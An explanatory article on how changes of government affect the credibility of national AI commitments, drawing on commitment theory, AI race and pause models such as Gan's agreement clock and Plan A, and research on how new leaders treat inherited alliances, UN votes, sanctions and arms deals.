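# Leadership turnover and the credibility of national AI commitments

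## What a national AI commitment is and why a new government threatens it

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, US President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden had signed fifteen months earlier. Biden's order was one line in a list of 78 revocations in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Its revocation ended a requirement that companies building powerful AI models share safety details with the government.

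Governments make many long-term promises about AI, such as to test powerful models before the public can use them, to restrict who can obtain certain chips, or to limit some kinds of AI development if other countries do the same. Elections and other transfers of power replace the leaders who made these promises, often well before the promises have achieved their purpose. Companies and other governments therefore have to decide how far to trust a promise when the leaders who made it may soon leave office.

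### Commitment and credibility

A commitment is a government's pledge to do something or to refrain from doing it. A commitment is credible when others believe the government will keep it, either because keeping it will be in the government's interest or because breaking it will be hard. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, defines the two terms in much the same way.

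*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "commitment" more strictly. An actor makes a commitment only by binding itself, so that going back on its word would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. By that standard, a minister's speech promising to test AI models would hardly count as a commitment, and an executive order that the next president can cancel might not count either. The looser meaning suits this subject better because people usually disagree about whether a government has bound itself at all.

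A government can make a promise hard to break by removing the option of breaking it or by attaching a penalty to doing so. In *Institutional commitments and democracy*, Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) illustrates the first with Hernán Cortés, who sank his own boats so that his men could not withdraw, and the second with anyone who makes a promise in front of witnesses and will lose face by breaking it. States can rarely remove the option, and rely on rules instead. Because the people who make rules can also unmake them, Sánchez-Cuenca holds that no commitment made through rules is ever fully credible. Article 79 of the German Basic Law, for example, puts certain other articles beyond amendment, but in his reading a parliament could amend Article 79 itself.

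### The commitment problem

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), which first came out in 1960, contains a very small example of the difficulty. A kidnapper would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner promises not to inform on him, and may mean every word of it. But once he is free he will have good reason to talk and no reason to keep quiet. The kidnapper can see this beforehand, so the prisoner stays where he is, although both men would prefer a release followed by silence. (Schelling does offer a way out, of a grim sort: the prisoner can commit a crime in front of his captor, who then has something to blackmail him with.)

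A commitment problem arises when a promise is sincere when made but unattractive when it falls due, and it can prevent a deal that both sides want. Early game theory assumed that deals, once struck, held. Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, points out that this assumption requires an outside enforcer who makes everyone keep their word. Without one, others will believe only those promises that the maker will still want to carry out when the time comes. Being free to break a promise later therefore makes it harder to reach a deal now. States mostly have no such enforcer. Suppose country B stops a large AI training run this year, and country A promises in return to hold back its own next year. By next year, A has already benefited from B's restraint and may no longer want to keep its promise.

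*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can struggle to make people believe its commitments even when it wants only what is best for its own citizens, has stable aims and understands the effects of its policies. In one of the paper's examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams or levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere. But they reason that once the houses stand, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build, and the army engineers then build the levees.

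The formal version has two periods. In the first, people act on their forecast of second-period policy. In the second, the government picks the best policy given what people have already done. An ideal plan would also account for how second-period policy affects first-period behaviour through the forecast. A government choosing in the second period has no reason to consider this effect, because that behaviour is already in the past. Its policy will match the ideal plan only if the forecast did not affect people's behaviour, or if their behaviour did not affect the result.

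All of this can happen without an election. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), an account of the work behind that year's economics prize, describes the situation as a game in which current and future policymakers are distinct players. In the flood-plain case, the two players have the same aims and differ only in when they act. After a handover of power, the later player may also have different aims.

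Sánchez-Cuenca quotes the political scientist Terry Moe on the two difficulties that result. A governing party can strike a deal today and renege on it tomorrow, and it cannot bind later governments. Solving one problem may do little to solve the other. A president who stakes a personal reputation on an AI agreement has a reason to honour it, but that reason does not carry over to a successor, who inherits the agreement's burdens after the other side has already delivered part of what it promised. Kydland and Prescott trace the harm to the same lack of control over successors: "there is no mechanism to induce future policymakers" to weigh how their choices shape what people do today.

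### New leaders, new backers and changed minds

Leadership turnover is the replacement of a country's head of government, by election or otherwise. It is easy to confuse with two other events that may accompany it.

Some leadership changes are also changes of support coalition, in which the new leader depends on different domestic groups from the old one. When Theresa May replaced David Cameron as British prime minister in 2016, the governing party stayed the same. When Trump replaced Biden, both the leader and the party changed. Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016), in *Measuring change in source of leader support*, built a dataset to tell such cases apart. It covered 169 countries and 2,412 leaders between 1919 and 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides scholars insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the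 year*, a page of the Quality of Government data collection, defines a change as one where the groups whose support lets a leader hold and use power differ from those that did the same for the predecessor. The leader's personality and rhetoric are not considered. The dataset is based on the idea that foreign policy may follow the interests of a leader's backers, in which case a new leader with the same backers need not alarm a treaty partner much.

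The other event is a change of mind by a leader who stays in office. Patell and Guest use the term "type shift" for any change in what a government wants after it has made a commitment, whether because new people take over or because the same people change their aims. They worry that the standard models of how states convince one another treat a state's aims as fixed. A gesture that would be convincing if aims were fixed can fail when everyone knows that they change. They suspect that AI makes this worse, because an adversary may expect a government to want dominance more as it gets closer to achieving it.

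The distinction affects which countries have the problem. If any new leader puts promises at risk, every country has it sooner or later. If the danger comes from new coalitions, it falls mainly on countries where power passes between rival camps, and a government that faces no contested elections looks like a steadier partner. If leaders who stay in office change course just as readily, such a government no longer has that advantage.

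### What it means for a commitment to survive

A commitment can outlive a government in name, if the order, body or agreement still formally exists, or in content, if officials are still doing what that government promised, whatever they now call it. Commitments often survive in one sense but not the other. For example, a government might pledge to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before their release, and set up an office to do the testing. After a change of government, any of five things can happen to the pledge.

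| Outcome | In name | In content | The testing pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Survives | Survives | The same office runs the same tests. |
| Renamed | Ends | Survives | An office with a new title runs the same tests. |
| Rewritten | Usually survives | Changes | The office stays open but tests for something else, or tests only when a company volunteers. |
| Lapsed | Often survives | Ends | Nobody cancels the pledge. Staff leave, money runs out and the testing stops. |
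| Revoked | Ends | Ends | The new government formally cancels the pledge and puts nothing like it in its place. |

These labels apply to individual promises, and a long document may contain dozens that meet different fates. Executive Order 14148 cancelled the 2023 AI order, but it directed two White House officials to "rescind, replace, or amend" the actions that agencies had already taken under the cancelled orders, as they saw fit. Two days later, the law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the future of many of those efforts was uncertain. Counting revoked documents will therefore overstate how much of a policy has gone, and counting surviving offices can understate it just as badly.

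The legal form of a promise also matters. Four forms come up repeatedly in the American case:

- An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies, which a later president can generally revoke alone, as Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains.
- A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the president's signature.
- A treaty, in American usage, is an international agreement that the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators voting consent.
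- An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president makes without that Senate vote.

Many AI pledges have none of these legal forms and exist only as declarations or joint statements. But a successor must act to undo a commitment with even the weakest legal form. Ben Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes an adviser to President George W. Bush who in 2008 described an order on budget earmarks as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with."

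### The argument from turnover

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, briefly raises the worry about AI promises in particular. Safety cooperation has to last for years or decades, but political systems run on much shorter timescales. According to the survey, long-term cooperation becomes nearly impossible when one administration negotiates standards that the next abandons. Its example is the 2023 order. Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

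1. The deal pays only if the parties keep it past the next handover. A limit on AI development that lasts two years and then collapses may leave the country that honoured it worse off than if it had never signed.

2. A new government may want out. It may answer to different backers, judge the risks of AI differently, or simply dislike what its predecessor signed.

3. It can get out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms-control and environmental agreements as models for a cap on the computing power used to train AI. He found that they mainly set out how to handle a state that wishes to leave before the goal has been met. For an AI agreement he recommends a right of withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

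4. Leaving costs it little. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's AI development, and concludes that damage to reputation would be the great powers' main reason to comply. The premise is that this damage, which political scientists count among "audience costs", will be too small to hold a new government, or will fall on its predecessor.

5. Rivals foresee all this and withhold their cooperation. They need not wait for a breach. Kydland and Prescott observed that a change of administration shifts people's expectations of policy at once, and with them what people do in the present. A rival that can read an election calendar may discount a promise on the day it hears it.

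If all five premises hold, a long AI agreement can fail before anyone breaks it, even if every leader involved is sincere. But most of the premises are matters of degree, and the outcome depends heavily on how far they hold. Suppose a rival gains 1 unit from restraining itself if the other side keeps its promise to the end, and loses 3 units if the other side abandons it partway through. Restraint then benefits the rival, on average, only if the chance that the promise holds is above 75 per cent. Suppose also that a handover is certain to come before the deal has produced its benefits, that the new government has an even chance of wanting to leave, and that nothing stops it if it does. The promise then has only a 50 per cent chance of holding, so the rival refuses the deal.

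If the election odds and the successor's wishes stay the same, but legal obstacles and the political damage of leaving stop a government that wants to leave in six cases out of ten, the chance of exit falls to 20 per cent. The chance that the promise holds rises to 80 per cent, and the rival should accept. These figures are invented, and they ignore the possibility that the original leader changes their mind. They also represent the rival's estimates, which may be wrong. A government whose successor would have kept the promise can still lose the deal because the rival expected the successor to break it.

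## How long AI race models and proposed deals need promises to last

The argument from turnover assumes that an AI deal is worthwhile only if the parties keep it past the next handover of power. Formal models of AI competition give this assumption little support, because many of them don't measure time in years and treat each country as a single player with fixed aims. Its support comes from proposals for treaties and pauses, under which governments would have to hold back AI development for years.

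### What race models take a state to be

In a race model, rivals choose between speed and safety while competing to build powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early one. Its players are "teams", which could be companies or countries. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Because safety slows a team down, its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

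When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each settles on

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or on full safety if the result is above 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity, meaning how much each minds a rival's success on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining term, *μ*, measures how far capability, as opposed to risk-taking, decides the race. With *μ* at 1 and two teams at maximum enmity, each picks *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one in two. With five such teams it is four in five.

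These choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to act more safely than they would in equilibrium. But each team in the model chooses only once, so an agreement could not expire or pass to a successor.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) applied this kind of analysis to international races. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) describes their central question as how risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive winning would be. That uncertainty is about national capabilities, not about who will govern a country next year.

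*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more explicit about how it models states. It examines a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. It adopts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is reckless under these assumptions because it could provoke a war or produce a system that nobody controls, and even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

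Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They propose verification so that each state can check that the other is complying. That would be enough if states had fixed aims, but a country with elections must also reassure its rival about future leaders, whose intentions inspectors cannot examine.

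Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two states each choose once between pausing and racing, and a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The most important quantity is *C*, the cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence (0.1 on the paper's scale). The paper's formulas then give three ranges:

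- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A promise can make a difference only in the middle range of *C*, because nobody would keep it below that range or need it above. In practice, the range a country is in depends on how large its government believes *C* to be, so an election could move it from one range to another. Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs for later work. They also acknowledge that they treat nations as rational actors, although the United States has two parties and a presidential election every four years. A ruling party that wants to stay in power may favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest.

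This omission weakens the paper's evidence. The paper cites Biden's 2023 executive order to show that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but Trump had revoked the order more than fifteen months before the paper appeared.

A race model can run over time without the players needing to make promises. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, with no end date. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high they can hold back indefinitely without promises, because slowing down is in each firm's own interest given how the other will respond. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but the firms' goals never change in the model, as if each country had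 a ruler who lived for ever and never had a change of mind.

One-shot race models need no lasting promise, and neither do the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Treaties and long pauses do need one, because each side must keep holding back after circumstances and leaders have changed. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt dangerous AI advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, and nobody can say who will be president by then.

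### Gan's agreement clock

Gan concludes that a pause between two rivals could not last very long even if neither government ever changed its aims, because both countries would keep acquiring computing power during the pause.

1. A follower is six months behind a leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader alone stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy.

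2. Both countries now stop capability research but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same. Their computing power, however, doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can close the gap faster. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

3. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's units, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Discovery in time turns the breakout into an open race. Cheating stops paying once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

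4. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 units it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the example's prices, that budget buys a 32 per cent chance of discovery only if the monitors have at least 6.89 months.

5. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth, and the countries no longer have reason to keep the agreement.

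Gan also varies the assumptions. The table compares some of the results with a US presidential term of 48 months.

| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold | Share of a 48-month term |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 | 39% |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 | 53% |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 | 66% |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds | – |
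| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 | 31% |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 | 26% |

The model's range ends at 31.8 months, which does not indicate a breakdown. The example's pause is due to last 36 months, so from 31.8 months on, the scheduled restart would come before any cheater could catch up.

Every figure in the table is shorter than one term. If a president began the pause on inauguration day, the agreement in the main example could fail in the second year, without any change of government. But a pause can begin at any point in a term. If every starting date is equally likely, a pause of 18.9 months has a 39 per cent chance of running past the next inauguration day, and one of 31.8 months has a 66 per cent chance. Better monitoring makes an agreement last longer, so the agreement is also more likely to span an election.

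Gan holds each country's values fixed throughout. The example puts the chance of catastrophe in an open race at 40 per cent, a figure meant to reflect how governments see the stakes. If voters in the leading country elected a government that put it at 30 per cent, and nothing else changed, racing would look less dangerous and the new government would pay less for monitoring. Under Gan's formulas, this fairly small change of opinion would move the last month of cooperation from 18.9 to about 12, cancelling out everything that matched safety research had added.

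Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, and other choices give very different answers. If the model uses the much higher risks from the scenario that supplies many of its inputs, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also assumes that a follower gains something valuable as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still does not reach the final level of capability first, even if the leader stays paused for all 36 months. If only finishing first matters, that cheating would achieve nothing. The model also leaves out repeated renewals of an agreement, which could make cooperation easier.

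### Plan A and the US election calendar

Some proposals would run much longer than Gan's example. *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In this plan, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan summarises the timetable as an agreement in 2029, a pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and a restart in 2040.

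| Date | Plan A | US presidency |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Agreement | The winner of the 2028 election takes office in January |
| November 2032 | Agreement in force | Election, with inauguration in January 2033 |
| 2035 | Pause begins | |
| November 2036 | Pause in force | Election, with inauguration in January 2037 |
| 2040 | Restart | Election in November |

The Twenty-second Amendment to the US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Whoever wins in 2028 must therefore leave by January 2037, about two years into the pause and three years before the restart. If that president serves only one term, the first handover comes in January 2033, and a second may follow four years later. Plan A depends on at least one president, and possibly two, keeping an agreement they did not sign. A successor might belong to the same party and share the signatory's goals, but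 the signatory will no longer be in office to ensure that the agreement is kept.

The number could be higher. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview about the plan with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, places the president's decision in 2028 or 2029. If Trump signed the deal in 2028, it would pass to a new president in January 2029 and to at least one more by January 2037. Plan A also lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers have not yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

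In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter who wrote some of the plan's text, calls a breakdown of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly. He wants the countries to get what they need from it within a decade or two. As precedents, he cites the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals for decades, under presidents of both parties, before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. He also cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years.

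Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that its agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that Plan A treats the United States as if its president could bind the country to a decade-long regime, when Congress, the courts and private companies all have a say. He adds that monitoring can reveal whether a state has broken a rule, but it gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rules as its leaders and its relative power change.

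### The arithmetic of several handovers

Let *q* be the chance that a given handover ends a promise. If *q* is the same for every handover and the handovers are independent, the promise survives *n* handovers with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The values of *q* in the table are invented.

| Chance that each handover ends the promise | Survives 1 handover | Survives 2 | Survives 3 | Survives 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
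| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 25% | 75% | 56% | 42% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |

A risk that seems tolerable at one election can be too high for an agreement that must last through several. The rival in the earlier example will restrain itself only if the promise has more than a 75 per cent chance of holding. With one handover ahead, the rival can accept any *q* below 25 per cent. With two, *q* must be below about 13 per cent, and with three, below about 9 per cent.

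The estimate that Friedman reports gives Plan A a 52 per cent chance of surviving its first ten years in good order. If handovers were the only threat, and the agreement faced two equally risky ones, each would have about a 28 per cent chance of ending or badly damaging it. The actual risk from each handover should be lower, since the estimate also covers other causes of failure, such as cheating or a war.

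The formula probably underestimates a promise's chance of surviving a long series of handovers. Some promises are sturdier than others, and one that has survived a change of president is more likely to be a sturdy one. Suppose half of all promises never fail at a handover and the other half have a 50 per cent chance of failing at each one. The average *q* is then 25 per cent, for which the formula gives a 56 per cent chance of surviving two handovers, but 62.5 per cent of the promises would survive both.

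### If powerful AI arrives within one term

One counterargument is that AI is moving too fast for elections to matter much. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In the *AI 2040* scenario, without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, during the term of a president who took office in January 2029.

The reply works for promises that have to last only until powerful AI arrives, such as a pledge to warn other governments about dangerous models over the next two years. It doesn't work for promises to delay that arrival, because governments have to keep their word for longer if the delay succeeds. Plan A runs for eleven years from agreement to restart. Its pause alone lasts five years, longer than a presidential term, and Kokotajlo is not sure that even a decade would be enough to solve alignment.

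A shorter pause could fit within one term, and Gan's simulations suggest that it might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months while safety research continues, and 7 per cent if both pause for 24 months. However, the leading country could lower the risk to 29 per cent by pausing alone for 12 months, so an agreement adds almost nothing in the first year. It becomes valuable in the second year, when a leading country that paused alone would fall behind. All these figures assume that the danger ends once one country finishes the race. If the trailing country's programme continues after that, the risk is 79 per cent with a mutual pause of 24 months and 99 per cent with a full-speed race.

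The premise also includes the stronger claim that a deal that collapses early may leave a country worse off than no deal. One reason, according to Kokotajlo, is that countries that pause and then resume racing may have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and AI will advance correspondingly faster. At Gan's assumed rate of growth, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months and a hundredfold increase about 40, so both could happen within a single term. To prevent this faster race, Plan A would have the countries destroy the data centres built after the deal was made if the deal breaks down.

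But both countries would keep whatever they had learned from safety research during the pause. How the collapse happens matters too. Gan's clock measures how much time a country has to catch a rival that cheats in secret. A new president who withdraws openly gives immediate warning to the other side, which can restart its own programme the same day.

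## How often new governments reverse foreign policy

A new president can withdraw from an AI agreement by announcing it. The argument from turnover assumes that a new government may well want to withdraw. There have been too few AI agreements to check this directly, but political scientists have studied what happened to alliances, United Nations votes, sanctions and arms deals when countries changed leaders, using data going back to 1919.

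### Coding a change of support coalition

Much of this work relies on the Change in Source of Leader Support (CHISOLS) dataset by Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016). According to *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl 2025), a change of leader in a democracy counts as a change of support coalition when the successor comes from a different party. In an autocracy, it counts when one ruling clique or regime displaces another, so a king's son inheriting the throne does not count, nor does one general replacing another from the same junta. About half of all leader changes count as changes of support coalition.

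A leader who keeps the predecessor's backers has reason to keep the policies they like, while a leader with new backers has less to lose by dropping them. If, for example, leaders with new backers dropped 20 per cent of the agreements they inherited and leaders with the same backers dropped 4 per cent, a study that combined two groups of similar size would find a rate of about 12 per cent. That rate would be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

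Party labels are a rough guide to which groups support a leader. Under the party rule, Germany's support coalition changed in 2021, when the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz succeeded the Christian Democrat Angela Merkel. But Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview about this research, says that she and Leeds would expect little change from that handover because the Social Democrats had also been in Merkel's government. The rule can also miss a change in supporters, because a party may win over new groups of voters or donors between one leader and the next.

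### Alliances

Frequent changes of leader help voters hold governments to account, but they might also make democracies bad at keeping long-term promises. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) used alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001 to test whether a change of support coalition made a government more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end.

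A change of coalition made an alliance more likely to end early in nondemocracies but had no effect in democracies. This counts against the idea that a government without contested elections is the safer partner. Such a government may go for decades without a handover, but when one comes, its alliances are at greater risk than a democracy's would be.

Democracies change coalitions more often than autocracies do, so even a small effect at each handover could add up. Suppose a democracy changes coalition three times in 25 years, with a 10 per cent chance each time of dropping an alliance, and an autocracy changes once, with a 30 per cent chance. Over the 25 years, the democracy has a 27 per cent chance of dropping the alliance, almost as high as the autocracy's. The alliance result is reassuring because it suggests that the effect in democracies is close to zero, not just smaller than in autocracies.

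Democracies may have this record partly because they are cautious about what they sign. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, examine whether democratic leaders design limited alliances that they expect to be able to honor. If they do, a rival can infer little from their good record with modest promises about whether they would keep a demanding one, such as a ten-year halt to advanced AI development.

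The study also counts a government as keeping an alliance if it formally remains a member, even if it neglects the alliance's military plans.

### UN votes, sanctions and the wider pattern

Democracies may keep their alliances only because treaties take some effort to leave. Votes in the UN General Assembly can help check this, because they do not bind the country that casts them and a new government can tell its diplomats to vote differently without asking its legislature.

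Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, found that countries changed how they voted at the United Nations when a new leader relied on different groups for support, especially in non-democracies. They concluded that democratic institutions keep policy consistent even in areas that a government can easily alter in the short term. This matters for AI because a president or minister can often act alone on it.

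*International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency* (DiLorenzo and Rooney, 2020) also uses UN votes, to test whether leader turnover still affects foreign policy when outside pressure, such as a powerful enemy, limits a country's options. The effects of turnover persisted across a wide range of international conditions, according to a summary by Old Dominion University. Competition between the United States and China may therefore not be enough to hold AI policy steady when either country changes its leader.

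*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) covers four policy areas in countries with more than 500,000 people between 1919 and 2018. Leeds and Mattes chose areas that differ in how much they divide society, how much control the leader has over them and whether international law applies.

| Policy area | Who can change it | Force in international law | After a change of support coalition |
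|---|---|---|---|
| Military alliances | Leader, often with the legislature | Binding if made by treaty | More change, mainly in nondemocracies |
| UN votes | Leader | None | More change, mainly in nondemocracies |
| Economic sanctions | Leader, sometimes with the legislature | Binding in some cases, such as UN sanctions | More change, mainly in nondemocracies, once the United States is left out |
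| Trade | Varies | Binding under trade agreements | More change in democracies and nondemocracies alike |

The United States keeps sanctions in place so consistently that including it in an analysis hides the effect of new coalitions in other countries. This is an encouraging sign for American commitments, though a sanction penalizes another country and an AI agreement would mostly restrain the United States itself.

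Leeds and Mattes conclude that democracies' foreign policies are no less stable than those of nondemocracies, and often more so. But a rival considering an AI deal needs to know how likely a particular promise is to survive the next election. Democracies could be more stable than nondemocracies and still not stable enough for the deal to be worth signing.

### Why democracies might be steadier

Leeds and Mattes offer two explanations, the first of which concerns how countries select their leaders. A democratic leader needs the support of a large part of the population, often around half of the voters, while the leader of an oligarchy might need only 5 per cent. Large coalitions are more likely to overlap, so successive leaders answer to some of the same people and have less reason to change course. Competition for voters in the middle also draws both parties towards moderate policies.

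The size of each leader's group of backers could greatly affect how many a new leader shares with the predecessor. If each group were a random half of the population, half of the new leader's backers would also have backed the predecessor, compared with only one in twenty if each group were a random 5 per cent.

But voters do not pick sides at random. Two successive presidents who each win 51 per cent of the same electorate could share as little as 2 per cent of it, so large coalitions alone do not guarantee much overlap. The explanation works only if many people are willing to vote for either party, or if the parties want similar things on the issue.

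The second explanation concerns how governments make policy. A democratic leader who wants to reverse a commitment may need help from people who disagree, among them legislators, judges and civil servants. Mattes gives several examples:

- President Rodrigo Duterte said that he would move the Philippines away from the United States and towards China. The shift did not materialise, partly because Philippine officials were so used to working within the American alliance.
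- South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court. A court ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country remained a member.
- In Trump's first term, Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia.

Legislatures seldom have a say in how diplomats vote at the UN, so they can hardly be the main reason that democracies vote consistently there. Either new leaders want much the same things as their predecessors, or civil servants keep the old policies in place. An AI policy that the president controls alone could last for the same reasons, but only if the parties broadly agree about it or the agencies have had time to get used to it.

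### Arms orders after a change of leader

Reversals also depend on how other countries respond to a new leader. After Myanmar's army overthrew the civilian government in February 2021, Russia, China, Singapore, India and Thailand kept supplying the army with weapons. Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam had also supplied Myanmar in the five years before the coup, but do not appear in the records of suppliers since.

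Mehrl examined whether arms suppliers generally pull back when a customer changes leader, and expected them to. A supplier cannot be sure what a new leader will do with the weapons. New leaders also tend to change their countries' alliances, UN votes and trade, which may persuade the supplier that the two governments no longer want the same things. Mehrl expected orders to drop most when new leaders had different backers than their predecessor and faced few checks on power.

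The data cover 1950 to 2022. Each observation pairs a buyer with a country that had recently sold it weapons, and records whether the buyer ordered any major conventional weapons from that supplier in a given year. Mehrl counted orders because deliveries can arrive years after a deal and may reflect a previous leader's decision. The fullest models compare each pair of countries with itself over time. They also adjust for worldwide shocks, such as the end of the Cold War, and for differences in wealth, military spending and involvement in conflict.

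The expected drop in orders did not appear. A change of leader had no statistically significant effect in any of the four main models. A change of support coalition had a significant effect only in the fullest model, where it lowered the chance of an order by about 1.5 percentage points. Mehrl considers this negligible because it equals 3.4 per cent of the standard deviation in orders among countries whose coalition had not changed.

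Autocracies also did not show the larger drop that Mehrl expected, even those where one person held most of the power. The few estimates that were barely distinguishable from zero were for countries outside these groups. The results were similar for each buyer's top three suppliers and for its largest supplier.

Mehrl suggests that suppliers keep selling weapons to preserve their influence when they fear a new leader will weaken ties with them. Mehrl has not tested this explanation, but it fits China's behaviour in Myanmar.

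These results are limited evidence of what new leaders want. An order requires the buyer, the supplier's government and a manufacturer to agree, so it does not reflect the wishes of any one of them alone. The yes-or-no measure also misses changes in volume, so a buyer that went from ten orders a year to one would show no change.

Arms deals are also easier to sustain than an AI pause would be. The buyer gets weapons and the supplier gets money and influence, so both sides usually gain from the next order, whoever is in power. In a pause, each side gives something up and may be tempted to let the other do so alone. An agreement to supply a friendly country with AI chips would be much more like an arms deal.

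### The polarisation objection

The main objection to applying these findings to the United States is that its politics have changed. The four-area data end in 2018, so they include Trump taking office in 2017 but not Biden in 2021 or Trump again in 2025. An average over a hundred years and most of the world's countries may be a poor guide to one unusually divided country today.

Mattes shares the concern that polarization could make foreign policy less stable. If voters move far enough apart, few remain in the middle to pull leaders towards moderate policies, and each change of party can bring a larger change of policy. Parties may also start to reverse each other's policies just because the other side made them, even when their own supporters gain nothing. Democratic backsliding, in which governments exclude voters and weaken the bodies that check them, would damage both sources of stability.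 Work from before the interview raised the same concern, including Schultz's *Perils of polarization for US foreign policy* (2017) and Myrick's *Towards the extremes* (2018), both of which Leeds and Mattes cite.

Recent American history offers some evidence that new governments reverse foreign policy. The United States left the Paris climate accord in Trump's first term, rejoined it under Biden and withdrew again after Trump returned. *Stability or Change?* summarises earlier research that found US foreign policy was less aligned with that of other Western states under the first Trump administration than under previous presidents. Trump's first-day revocations in 2025 also look like the wholesale reversals that Mattes describes.

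Mattes replies that even Trump's first term was less of a break than it seemed. Trump often attacked NATO, but the United States stayed in, partly because Congress voted overwhelmingly to support the alliance. Biden kept much of Trump's foreign policy. He continued to treat China as a threat, kept the trade war going and completed the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Mattes thinks Biden changed little on trade partly because he and Trump were competing for the same blue-collar voters. Biden did take a much harder line on Russia, but mainly because Russia had invaded Ukraine.

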